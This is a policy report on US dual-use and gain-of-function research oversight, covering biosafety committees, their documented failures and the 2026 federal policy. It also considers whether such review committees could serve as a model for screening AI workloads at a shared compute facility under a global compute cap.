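# Dual-use research review committees as a model for screening AI workloads

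## What is a dual-use review committee, and why consider one for AI computing?

A dual-use review committee examines research that could be used for both good and harm, and either decides whether it may go ahead or advises whoever decides. Many committees can attach conditions to their approval, such as stricter laboratory containment, and some have a say in what researchers publish. Biologists have worked under such committees since the 1970s. The United States has several layers of them, and its government last rewrote the rules in July 2026.

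Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. The best-known biological case is research on H5N1 avian influenza. In 2011, two projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, set off a long dispute because they studied how the virus could spread between mammals through the air. H5N1 had killed an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it but did not pass easily from person to person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. Supporters wanted to know how such a virus adapts, so that vaccines and surveillance could be ready. Opponents feared that the virus could be released by accident, and that the published results would help someone deliberately cause a pandemic.

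Much of biology is dual-use in some remote sense, so US policy has focused on a narrower class called dual-use research of concern (DURC). This is life sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

AI research can also be dual-use. Biologists can train a model to design proteins and use it to propose parts of a vaccine, but someone who wants to cause harm could use the same model to design a toxin. Some scientists recommend AI design tools as a safer substitute for experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable, so a rule that kept AI out of biology would also give up some safety benefits.

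### The four points of review

Reviewers can examine a biology project before it is funded, before the experiment starts, while the work is under way, and before publication. The newest American rules, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), apply at all four stages. They focus on "gain-of-function" work, experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research can no longer receive federal money. An agency may still fund "potential DGOF" research, which could lead to the same outcomes, after an independent review.

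Before funding, the researcher must sign an attestation, a written statement of whether the project falls in one of these categories. If it might, the researcher and the institutional review entity (IRE), a group of at least five people at the university or company, write a first analysis of risks and benefits and send it with the proposal. If the agency wants to fund the project, the researcher and the IRE write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. Both documents go to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single national board, which makes a recommendation to the agency.

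Before the experiment starts, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews the laboratory work. IBCs review work with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have combined from different sources), and many institutions also have them review work with other biological hazards. During the project, the IRE checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. A researcher who finds that a project may have become DGOF research must stop the work immediately and notify the IRE and the funding agency within 24 hours. The policy is loosest on publication. Journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure, but the policy does not require them to.

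| Point of review | Who reviews | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before funding | The IRE, then the ITPRB, then the funding agency | The IRE and the ITPRB advise; the agency approves, attaches conditions or refuses |
| Before the experiment | The IBC | Approve, attach conditions on containment, or refuse |
| During the work | The IRE, at least yearly; the funding agency | The IRE can change the risk plan, subject to the agency's approval; the agency can withdraw funding |
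| Before publication | Journal editors and their expert referees | Approve, ask for changes, or refuse; each journal sets its own procedure |

Part of this system is not yet in place. Agencies have 90 days from 20 July 2026 (until 18 October) to set up the ITPRB and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. Projects already flagged as potential DGOF research stay paused in the meantime, according to NIH's 2026 notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

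The powers in the table also depend mostly on funding, because US biosafety policies bind institutions chiefly through the terms of their grants (Congressional Research Service, *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, 2024). The Federal Select Agent Program is the only programme backed by legal penalties, and it covers only a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. A company that pays for its own pathogen research can therefore remain largely outside these rules. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector does about a quarter of the human pathogen research in the United States.

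### How the American rules developed

- 1976: NIH issues its Guidelines on recombinant DNA, the founding rules for local biosafety review.
- 2004: The Fink report, from a committee of the US National Research Council, lists seven kinds of experiment that call for review.
- 2012: The first DURC policy tells federal agencies to look for such research in what they fund.
- 2014: A second DURC policy gives research institutions their own duty to review.
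- 2017: The P3CO framework (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight) adds department-level review before funding.
- May 2024: The White House science office merges the DURC and P3CO rules into one policy, due to start in May 2025.
- May 2025: A presidential executive order suspends federally funded DGOF research and calls for a new policy.
- July 2026: The new policy bars federal money for DGOF research, creates the ITPRB and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

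The 1976 NIH Guidelines are the oldest layer of oversight and have lasted longest. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH credits them with the biosafety framework for much of today's research and proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards. Later layers changed much faster, usually after something had alarmed people. The H5N1 dispute and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories led the White House to pause funding for selected gain-of-function studies in October 2014. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, and the deliberations that followed produced the P3CO framework. The 2025 executive order came after the COVID-19 pandemic had revived the argument over gain-of-function work. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, lists the order alongside bills that members of Congress had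 already introduced to create an independent review board.

Most of the seven outcomes that define DGOF research had already appeared in the Fink report, as the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) observes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. But the rules on who must look for these outcomes, and in which projects, have changed repeatedly. The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 applied only to federally funded projects that used one of 15 listed agents or toxins in one of seven listed kinds of experiment, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Under the 2026 policy, which drops the list of agents, reviewers judge the risk.

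### Compute caps and shared facilities

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, usually measured in arithmetic operations. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of these operations on scarce, expensive chips, so several authors have proposed controlling the most dangerous AI development by controlling compute. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes the simplest version, a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold of computing resources. The treaty would also start negotiations on an international agency to enforce the cap. The argument for such a blunt rule is that nobody can yet inspect a model and predict how it will behave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emphasizes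 that developers cannot say with certainty why a model made a given choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

Some proposals stop short of a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the treaty designs published since 2023, and its forum summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, recommends a threshold above which development would need rigorous oversight, including model audits.

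A cap of either kind would need limits on hardware to back it up, and those limits create the problem of access. One plan would have member states move their AI chips into declared, monitored data centres, and would limit any unmonitored site to the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The research group Epoch AI has put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At half of a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 16 chips would need almost 2,000 years for a run of that size. Under such a rule, a laboratory could still do small experiments on its own machines, but a university or a small state with larger plans would need time on a monitored site run by someone else.

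A shared compute facility, an international data centre open to states and researchers, is one way to provide access to AI computing under the global cap. Even the strictest texts include the aim of keeping access open. The preamble of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, commits its parties to preserving the benefits of AI systems while avoiding the dangers.

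No such facility exists, and no treaty imposes a global compute cap. Any claim about how a review committee would perform there is an argument from precedent. The published proposals that come nearest differ a good deal in what the facility would be for:

- Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. It would be a single secure institution, and the only one in the world with permission to train models above the threshold.
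- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. States would share the cost of a large computing cluster, and could devote it either to training advanced models safely or to research on controlling them.
- The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance* starts with record-keeping. A consortium founded with support from the G7 countries, and open to every state, would collect data on who controls compute and who can use it. A later multilateral body could then manage access, so that malicious or careless users never get enough to do significant damage.

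MAGIC has a problem that the other two can avoid. If nobody knows how to build AI safely beyond the threshold, an international institution that crosses it runs the same risk as a company would. If the threshold is low enough that crossing it is harmless, states will want to cross it for their own projects. This objection is strong against a facility that is exempt from the cap, but much weaker against one that works below the cap and shares out what the cap permits. A review committee makes most sense for the second kind of facility.

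*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites public computing programmes in the United States and Europe as evidence that governments can supply compute on a large scale, although the users of these programmes do not govern them.

### Why the operator would have to choose

The operator of a shared facility would receive requests to run workloads. A workload is a computing job, or a set of related jobs, run for a stated purpose, such as training a model, fine-tuning it (training an existing model further on a narrower set of data) or evaluating what it can do. The cap would rule out jobs above the threshold without any committee. It would not settle whether smaller jobs should run, because it limits the amount of computing they use, not their purpose. A fine-tuning job far below the threshold could turn a general model into one that specializes in pathogen design, while a much larger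 job might be a safety test. A developer might also split one forbidden training run into several requests that each look permissible.

Someone would have to read the requests and tell these cases apart. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI work is one of the hard parts of verifying a treaty. The operator is in the best position to try. A cloud provider can secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers do and cut them off. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* adopts these four roles from earlier work on compute governance. An operator with too few machines for all its applicants would have to rank the requests anyway, so the practical choice is whether to include a safety review in the ranking.

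The existing biology committees would not be suited to screening AI workloads. The 2026 policy covers computational research once a proposal includes plans to make a resulting biological agent that counts as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) or potential DGOF research. Purely computational work, including designing new biological agents with software, remains permitted unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the overlap of AI and biology, but, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes, the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous projects. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey, in a *Nature* article excerpted by Homeland Security Newswire, want dual-use policies to take account of AI. Even if governments agreed, a laboratory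 safety committee would be poorly suited to reviewing a training run.

Biology is still the obvious place to look for a model. Research funders and compute operators can both refuse applicants something they need. Both would see many harmless proposals and a few dangerous ones, from applicants who know more about the work than the reviewers do. An operator's refusal might be harder to get around, because a biologist whom an agency turns down can look for private money, while under an effective cap there would be few other places to run a large job.

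### Three tests of the biological record

How far compute operators can rely on this precedent depends on how well biological review has worked. Three tests cover most of what matters to them.

A dangerous project can go uncaught because it never reaches the committee, or because the committee looks at it and sees no problem. The dispute over NIH-funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology concerns the first kind of failure. NIH reportedly concluded that the project fell outside both the 2014 pause and the P3CO framework, while critics maintain that both should have covered it. The share of dangerous projects that review catches is hard to calculate because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, institutions report laboratory incidents under differing rules and no single repository collects the reports.

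A review committee is captured when its members decide in the interest of those they review, or of a patron, instead of the public. Under the 2026 policy, IRE members may not have a conflict of interest with the research they review. But they may work for the institution that will receive the grant, so their employer can still have a stake in the decision. At an international facility, similar pressure would come from the states that pay for the machines.

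The ITPRB should finish a review within 90 days where practicable, and within 30 days for urgent cases. Each year, it may also audit up to a quarter of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their project needs no special review. These limits suit laboratory projects that last for years, but they may not suit computing jobs, which can finish in a few hours and which their owners may want to change and rerun the same afternoon.

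## How do local biosafety committees review an experiment, and how reliably?

Almost every research university in the United States has an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews laboratory work before it starts. Since the 1980s, auditors, activists and journalists have investigated how well these committees work. The evidence is better on whether the committees meet and keep records than on whether they make good decisions.

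### From registration to incident report

A researcher who wants to deliver a gene to mice using an adeno-associated virus, a small virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells, starts by registering the project with her institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Under the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), the head of each laboratory is responsible for its compliance, and anyone unsure which rules apply should register anyway. If an institution receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research, the Guidelines cover all such research there, regardless of who funds it, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*.

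The next step is to find the experiment's category. The Guidelines sort experiments into six categories, depending on who must agree to the work. The table follows MIT's *NIH Guidelines Cheat Sheet* (2013) but leaves out a national review that NIH has since abolished.

| Section of the Guidelines | Who must agree | When |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | The IBC and the NIH director | Before the work starts |
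| III-B | The IBC and NIH | Before the work starts |
| III-C (gene transfer into people) | The IBC and the board that protects human research subjects | Before any participant enrols |
| III-D | The IBC | Before the work starts |
| III-E | Nobody, but the researcher notifies the IBC | When the work starts |
| III-F | Nobody, because the work is exempt | |

Section III-A covers rare cases, such as deliberately making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to control it. Until 2019, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a national panel mainly of university scientists, also reviewed experiments in III-A and III-C. NIH replaced it with a new committee that December. Edward Hammond (2020) writes in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* that the change went almost unnoticed outside science. Much of the evidence about IBCs comes from Hammond, who ran the Sunshine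 Project, a group that monitored research on biological weapons agents.

Most work is exempt from review. In *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), GAO estimated that only about 16% of the experiments the Guidelines had covered in 1976 still needed it. At 70% of the public-sector institutions GAO surveyed, the IBC or its chair had the main responsibility for deciding which experiments needed review. At 19%, the researcher did, so a mistaken exemption could keep a project from reaching the committee at all.

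The committee also decides how the laboratory must contain the organism. American laboratories use four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 for work with little risk to BSL-4 for the most dangerous pathogens. Members consider how harmful the agent is, where the inserted DNA comes from and what that DNA does. They also check that the laboratory has suitable rooms and trained staff. The right level is not always obvious. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) gives a first-hand account of a New York Medical College meeting where members debated whether a study with adeno-associated viruses belonged in BSL-1 or BSL-2.

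Before a vote, someone with the right expertise needs to read the protocol, the written plan for the experiment. Zach Adelman, who chaired the IBC at Virginia Tech, told Undark that protocols there ran to between 50 and 100 pages. He assigned each one to members who knew the field or, if nobody on campus did, to someone at another institution. The full committee then has to meet, in person or by phone or video. According to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, members may share documents and comments by e-mail beforehand but may not vote that way, because NIH wants meetings to have written minutes and be open to the public.

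NIH does not set a quorum, but it recommends that at least one member from outside the institution attend every meeting. The minutes must name the researcher and the project, cite the relevant section of the Guidelines, record the containment level and confirm that the laboratory staff are properly trained. They should also give the main points of discussion and the reasons for the decision.

The IBC must periodically review continuing projects, and researchers must tell it when their plans change. Under the rules in the University at Albany's *About the IBC*, a researcher can file a modification to add a project that uses only approved procedures and materials, but must file a new application to use a new procedure or substance, or to make a change that might affect the risk. The committee can also require a full application when it thinks a proposed modification is too large.

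If something goes wrong, the institution may have to report it to NIH. The reportable incidents in William & Mary's *IBC Federal Regulations* include spills and accidents that breach containment, or that expose staff or animals to organisms containing recombinant DNA. NIH depends on institutions to be candid about these incidents. According to *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007), a centrifuge malfunctioned in April 2006 in a BSL-3 laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin that was handling genetically engineered influenza viruses. The university treated the researcher with drugs and decontaminated the laboratory, but did not report the accident to the federal government.

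### Who sits on the committee

An IBC must have at least five members, who together know enough about recombinant DNA to judge the risks to public health and the environment. At least two must be unaffiliated with the institution, according to the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Committee Membership*. The institution still chooses the members. At UNT Health, a university in Texas, a vice president appoints them for three-year terms and may make the university's biosafety officer the chair.

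The unaffiliated members are meant to represent the local community, but many of them are scientists. GAO found in 1987 that their most common background was genetic engineering, which the chairs rated the least valuable background for these members. At the University of California, Davis, the unaffiliated members included a biosafety officer from UC Berkeley and an employee of a local biotechnology company, according to *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, an article in The UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper, about a Sunshine Project survey.

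Still, outside members who know the science can help. At a Columbia University meeting that Undark's reporter attended, a community member with clinical research experience asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had a good enough plan to keep them apart. A neighbour with no scientific training might not have thought to ask. Most of the chairs in GAO's survey valued their outside members, and 76% would have kept them even if the rules had not required it. But 44% of public-sector chairs agreed that these members had contributed very little to reviews.

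### What NIH can do to an institution

The Guidelines are not law, because the scientists who shaped them in the 1970s wanted to govern themselves. When Senator Edward Kennedy proposed that an independent commission regulate genetic engineering, major scientific organizations helped defeat his bill. NIH can withdraw funding from an institution that breaks the rules, or require it to get NIH's approval before starting any recombinant DNA project, but it has rarely imposed such severe penalties. Field's *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, reported that by 2005 the responsible office had cut off funds only once in about 30 years, after a professor took a gene-therapy study abroad to avoid review.

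NIH does not audit the committees. Jessica Tucker, a senior NIH official, told Undark that audits were not really the agency's role as a funder, and that it worked with institutions on problems as they arose. Institutions can assess their own committees with NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Self-Assessment Tool* (2014).

NIH has sometimes used its influence well. Around 2007 it decided that the Virginia Tech committee was not working properly and made its members review all the relevant research on campus again. Adelman said that researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping", and that some senior colleagues became confrontational when he told them their plans weren't good enough. He came to think that an IBC can work if it has a committed chair and strong support from the university.

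NIH was easier on the Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory in Maryland. Hammond complained to NIH in July 2004 that the institute's committee had met only twice in its history. NIH wrote to the institute three months later, and the institute admitted that nine projects had not been properly reviewed but said that 116 others did not need review. The committee reviewed the nine projects in January 2005, and NIH closed the case that May. Hammond found no sign in the correspondence that NIH had checked the claim about the 116.

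Companies can leave the system. In November 2006, Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to give him their minutes. By September 2007, eight companies had provided at least some minutes, while 17 had withdrawn their committees from the NIH register. Because many companies join voluntarily, enforcing the rules can reduce the number of laboratories that follow them.

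### What committee chairs told GAO

GAO's 1987 survey is old, but it is the most complete. That May, GAO sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH and promised to keep their answers confidential. It received 261 replies (84%), 205 from the public sector and 56 from private companies.

| What the chairs reported | Public sector | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| The committee had not met about recombinant DNA in the past two years | 25% | 9% |
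| Full meetings decided all non-exempt proposals | 32% | 41% |
| The chair sometimes decided alone | 44% | 33% |
| The committee rarely or never refused a proposal | 93% | 98% |
| Non-exempt work was at least somewhat likely to happen without the committee's knowledge | 35% | 26% |

GAO concluded that the committees had generally complied with the Guidelines. Some of the figures look worse than they are. About one public-sector committee in eight had little reason to meet because it had received no recombinant DNA proposals in the previous year. The low refusal rate could also mislead, because researchers may have fixed many of the problems before the vote. At 84% of public-sector institutions, committee members had consulted with researchers about compliance in the previous two years, and about half of the chairs said that their committee sometimes approved proposals with changes.

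The last row is more worrying. Chairs have no reason to exaggerate the likelihood of unreviewed work. GAO also compared chairs' answers with an earlier survey, in which researchers at 25 universities had said they were considering releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment within five years. The IBC chairs at 16 of these universities said they had reviewed no such proposals and did not expect any in the next two years. Some of the researchers may have dropped their plans, but a case at Montana State University shows that a committee can be the last to learn of an experiment.

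In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a professor at Montana State University, injected genetically engineered bacteria into 14 elm trees to test a treatment for Dutch elm disease. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told him he needed the agency's approval first. He wrote to the university's institutional biosafety committee (IBC) almost a month after the experiment had begun. The committee had existed officially only since December 1986. Its chair had written to every department asking about such projects, but Strobel had not replied, and the chair had told GAO that he expected no releases. The committee later decided that the EPA's rules applied but that the NIH Guidelines probably did not, because it did not think the strain contained recombinant DNA. The university's president reprimanded Strobel, and the EPA sent him a letter. The committee's chair thought these sanctions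 were too light.

A shared compute facility might avoid this problem, because a job can't run there unless the operator schedules it. An applicant could still give a misleading description of the job's purpose, and a committee would have to rely on that description unless the operator could check it.

### What happened when outsiders asked for the minutes

In January 2004, Hammond began faxing IBCs across the country to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings, which the Guidelines entitle any member of the public to see. Accounts of the survey's size differ. Undark reported 390 letters, which fits the "nearly 400" in Field's article. In October 2004, the UCSD Guardian reported 439 committees at universities, institutes and companies. Field's article also gives a figure of 218, which counts only the college and university committees that Hammond evaluated.

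The difference between 390 and 439 is harder to explain. Hammond may have added committees after the first mailing, or one letter may have covered several committees at the same institution. When the Sunshine Project (2006) began its next survey, it counted 444 committees registered with NIH, so 439 was probably nearly all registered committees at the time.

Field reported that 82% of public universities and 79% of private ones eventually replied, compared with 45% of biotechnology companies. But only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes that showed the committee reviewing protocols. Hammond concluded in his report on the survey, *Mandate for Failure*, that fewer than 5% of the committees provided an "adequate" level of public oversight.

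Committees and NIH replied that many universities had misunderstood the Guidelines, which were broadly written and open to several interpretations. The Guidelines indeed did not specify how committees should meet, and several universities had been reviewing protocols by e-mail or telephone. The Medical College of Wisconsin said that its committee had reviewed 222 protocols in three and a half years, but it could document this only with approval letters. Rockefeller University, which said that it had reviewed 161 protocols, had one set of minutes. Missing minutes therefore do not prove that nobody had read the proposals.

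NIH acknowledged in a May 2004 memo to the committees, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004), that its Guidelines did not prescribe in detail how to take minutes. Tulane and Rockefeller both said that their committees began meeting in person after NIH issued this guidance.

Vague rules can't explain everything Hammond found, though. The Guidelines clearly stated the right to see the minutes, yet a biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii admitted that he had written two sets of minutes from memory after the request came in. According to Hammond, Utah State University's IBC had approved at least 48 protocols before anyone organized the committee. He also reported that the University of Georgia's committee never reviewed experiments at a nearby federal laboratory that recreated major genes of the 1918 influenza virus, although it was responsible for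 reviewing research there.

There is less evidence about how well committees review the projects they do see. In one case that Hammond described to Congress, the IBC at the University of Wisconsin–Madison let researchers handle genetic copies of the Ebola virus at BSL-3 in 2005 and 2006, although the Guidelines called for BSL-4. NIH funded the research and did not notice the mistake. One case is little evidence of how often this happens. Minutes are a poor way to find out, because a reader can spot such an error only if they include enough technical detail.

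### Matching minutes to grants

For his 2006 survey, Hammond asked for three years of minutes, and this time he could check them. He and Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute, chose 100 institutions with laboratories at BSL-3 or above. They searched three federal databases for grants that seemed to need that level of containment and looked for each grant in the minutes.

The minutes covered all the relevant grants at only two institutions, at least half at 11 others, less than half at 28, and none at 27. The remaining 32 institutions had no relevant grants in the databases.

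Hammond's statement to Congress that grants and reviews could not be fully matched at 98% of the institutions overstates the problem, because 32 of the 100 had no grants to match. Still, 55 of the other 68 (81%) had minutes for fewer than half of their grants. Matching grants to minutes also cannot distinguish poor review from poor record-keeping. Only 27% of the 100 institutions routinely named the organisms in their minutes, so a committee could have reviewed a grant carefully and still failed the test. The figures are best read as the share of research that an outsider could confirm had been reviewed. That confirmation matters nearly as much to the public as the review itself, because nobody else was checking.

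In a talk at Stanford in February 2008, Race presented an analysis of survey data from hundreds of institutions. According to the abstract, CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), she found "serious ongoing problems" with how IBCs followed the Guidelines and thought the system needed immediate improvement or replacement. Her conclusion is not fully independent of Hammond's, since she worked with him on the 2006 data.

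Another group of researchers found similar problems when they surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reported that many of the committees that replied broke NIH's rules by not training their members or by approving research without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to make sure the right experiments reached the IBC. Committees that don't work well are probably less likely to answer a survey, so the true figures may be worse.

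In the autumn of 2021, Undark ran its own, much smaller test by asking eight institutions in the New York City area for minutes and an invitation to a meeting. None had sent minutes after six weeks. Four eventually sent both minutes and an invitation, and a fifth had minutes ready after almost five months. The reporter observed three meetings, which were brisk and substantive. This suggests that secretive committees can still review experiments well, although these committees had agreed to let a reporter watch and may not be typical.

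Some people in the field think the critics exaggerate. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that weak programmes were rare in her experience, because an institution has too much to lose from an accident. But *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper that draws on conversations with biosafety staff and researchers, describes American practice as "fragmented, uneven" and highly dependent on what each institution can afford.

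### Public minutes since June 2025

Until 2025, institutions had to share their minutes only on request. On 28 March of that year, NIH announced that institutions would have to post the approved minutes of every IBC meeting held from 1 June onwards on a public website and keep them there for at least five years. They may remove trade secrets, home addresses and details that would directly compromise security, but not information that is already widely available, such as the names of researchers or the agents they use. Howard University's *NIH NOT-OD-25-082 Guidance June 1, 2025* (2025) notes that NIH also said it would publish the membership lists of all active committees.

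Some institutions followed the rule quickly. The University of Florida's *2025 Meeting Minutes* (2025) links to the minutes of 14 meetings between June and December, two a month. Florida Atlantic University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* lists six sets from the same period.

Committee minutes vary a lot in quality. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) covers a 48-minute meeting on 13 June. It records that the chair declared a conflict of interest because the committee was discussing one of the chair's own protocols, but it does not name the protocol or include any of the discussion. It also lists seven people as present and eight votes to adjourn. The work on the agenda fell outside the NIH Guidelines, so the detailed rules on minutes may not have applied, but a member of the public would learn almost nothing about the review from this document.

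The new rule makes Hammond's survey much easier to repeat, since anyone can now look for the minutes without requesting them by fax. A repeat survey would show which committees meet and what they record, but not whether a committee chose the right containment level, unless the minutes gave enough reasoning for another expert to check.

### The draft policy of August 2026

NIH published its proposed replacement for the Guidelines on 19 August 2026. The draft defines biohazards to include natural bacteria and viruses that cause disease in people, toxins and genetically modified cells. Most IBCs already review more than the Guidelines require, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The draft would make this broader review mandatory.

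The policy would also apply to more institutions, because it would bind any that receive NIH funding, not only those that receive it for recombinant DNA research.

In return, NIH proposes to "remove red tape" for low-risk research. The draft sorts projects by risk into federal, institutional and investigator oversight. This could free committees to spend more time on dangerous work, but if a researcher wrongly puts a project in the lowest tier, the committee may never look at it. GAO found the same weakness in 1987.

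Other parts of the draft address the old complaints more directly. Field reported in 2005 that NIH did not require IBCs to certify that they were following the rules, though it did require this of the boards that protect human research subjects. According to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by CITI Program, a company that trains research staff, the new policy would introduce formal assurances from institutions and new requirements on incident reports and documentation. It would also set up a centre to analyse biosafety incident data, which could help make up for the lack of a single national collection of reports.

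Comments on the draft close on 19 October 2026, and none of its provisions are in force. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so it could not apply before April 2027. NIH has asked for ideas on how to encourage institutions it doesn't fund to comply voluntarily, but 17 companies left the register after Hammond's complaints, so encouragement alone may not achieve much.

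## How do the rules decide which research needs extra review?

A small share of the projects that come before an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) also need a dual-use or gain-of-function review. The US government has changed how it selects these projects several times since 2012. It began with a short list of dangerous agents. The July 2026 policy has no such list, so reviewers have to judge what an experiment might produce.

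### Fifteen agents and seven effects

Under the DURC policies of 2012 and 2014, a project needed extra review if it used one of 15 listed agents or toxins and if researchers could reasonably expect at least one of seven effects. According to Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, the effects were:

- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it, without a clinical or agricultural reason;
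- making it resist useful drugs or evade detection;
- making it more stable, or easier to transmit or disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

All 15 agents were also on the Federal Select Agent Program's list, so the policies mostly affected scientists who already dealt with government oversight. The rule was also quick to apply, because a researcher who didn't work with any of the 15 had nothing further to check, however worrying the experiment was.

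The 2017 P3CO framework had no list of pathogens. It covered research that experts would expect to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. A pathogen counted as a potential pandemic pathogen if it was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause a lot of serious illness or death. A virus found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous it was. So officials were judging research by its expected outcomes well before 2026, but only for pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

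### The two categories of 2024

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the two approaches. Category 1 kept a list but expanded it to more than 100 pathogens and toxins, by Godbold's count. The list included every select agent, everything in NIH's highest risk group (Risk Group 4) and most of Risk Group 3, but left out some familiar pathogens such as HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. The category's nine outcomes mostly rearranged the old effects. If a project matched both the list and an outcome, the institution or the funding agency judged whether someone could use the results to cause serious harm with little or no modification.

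Category 2 replaced P3CO. It covered work with any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and work likely to turn a harmless or mild pathogen into one that could. The four outcomes were greater transmissibility in people, greater virulence in people, better evasion of human immunity, and making or using an extinct or already enhanced pandemic pathogen. These projects could also need approval from the federal department above the funding agency.

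The policy never took effect because the executive order of May 2025 came out the day before the policy was due to start. NIH then issued a notice on suspending and terminating grants, while the Department of Agriculture wrote separate guidance for its own researchers (Kuiken, Congressional Research Service, 2025). Godbold and colleagues cite reports that both NIH's policy office and the scientists NIH funds struggled to apply the order's criteria consistently.

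### The July 2026 definitions

The U.S. government's 2026 policy covers work with any biological agent, a term that includes almost any microbe, or part of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so bread mould would qualify. Its seven outcomes are close to those in the 2012 policy, but it drops the exception for experiments that weaken vaccines for a clinical or agricultural reason. Instead, a footnote tells reviewers to weigh the possible benefits for medicines and vaccines against the possible harm.

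The rules ban dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which is any project that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could have significant negative societal consequences. A project that could have the same consequences but only "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes is potential DGOF research and goes to the national board.

Under the policy, research has the "potential" for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would expect that outcome "to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" in almost the same words, so the likelihood that triggers a review has barely changed. The new policy adds a ban at a higher threshold, "substantial risk", which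 it does not define.

Other terms are loose as well. The policy defines significant negative societal consequences as an event with a "substantially negative outcome" for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. That could include an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The policy gives examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but no figures. Researchers with funded projects that the board has not reviewed must also halt work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research", so the rule covers work that only might count as potential DGOF research.

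| | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2024, Category 1 | 2024, Category 2 | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 on a list | More than 100 on a list | Any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that the work may turn into one | Any biological agent |
| Outcomes | Seven | Nine | Four, all about people | Seven |
| Likelihood | Reasonably anticipated | Reasonably anticipated | Reasonably anticipated | Non-trivial for review, "substantial" for a ban |
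| Result | Institutional and agency review | Institutional and agency review | Departmental review as well, where there is a department above the agency | National board review, or no federal money |

### One project under three definitions

Suppose a veterinary laboratory studies a hypothetical virus that infects cattle and occasionally farm workers. NIH has put the virus in Risk Group 3, but it is not one of the original 15 agents. A vaccine exists, but it protects fewer animals each year. The laboratory wants to compare how well the vaccine works against several altered forms of the virus so that the manufacturer can update the vaccine.

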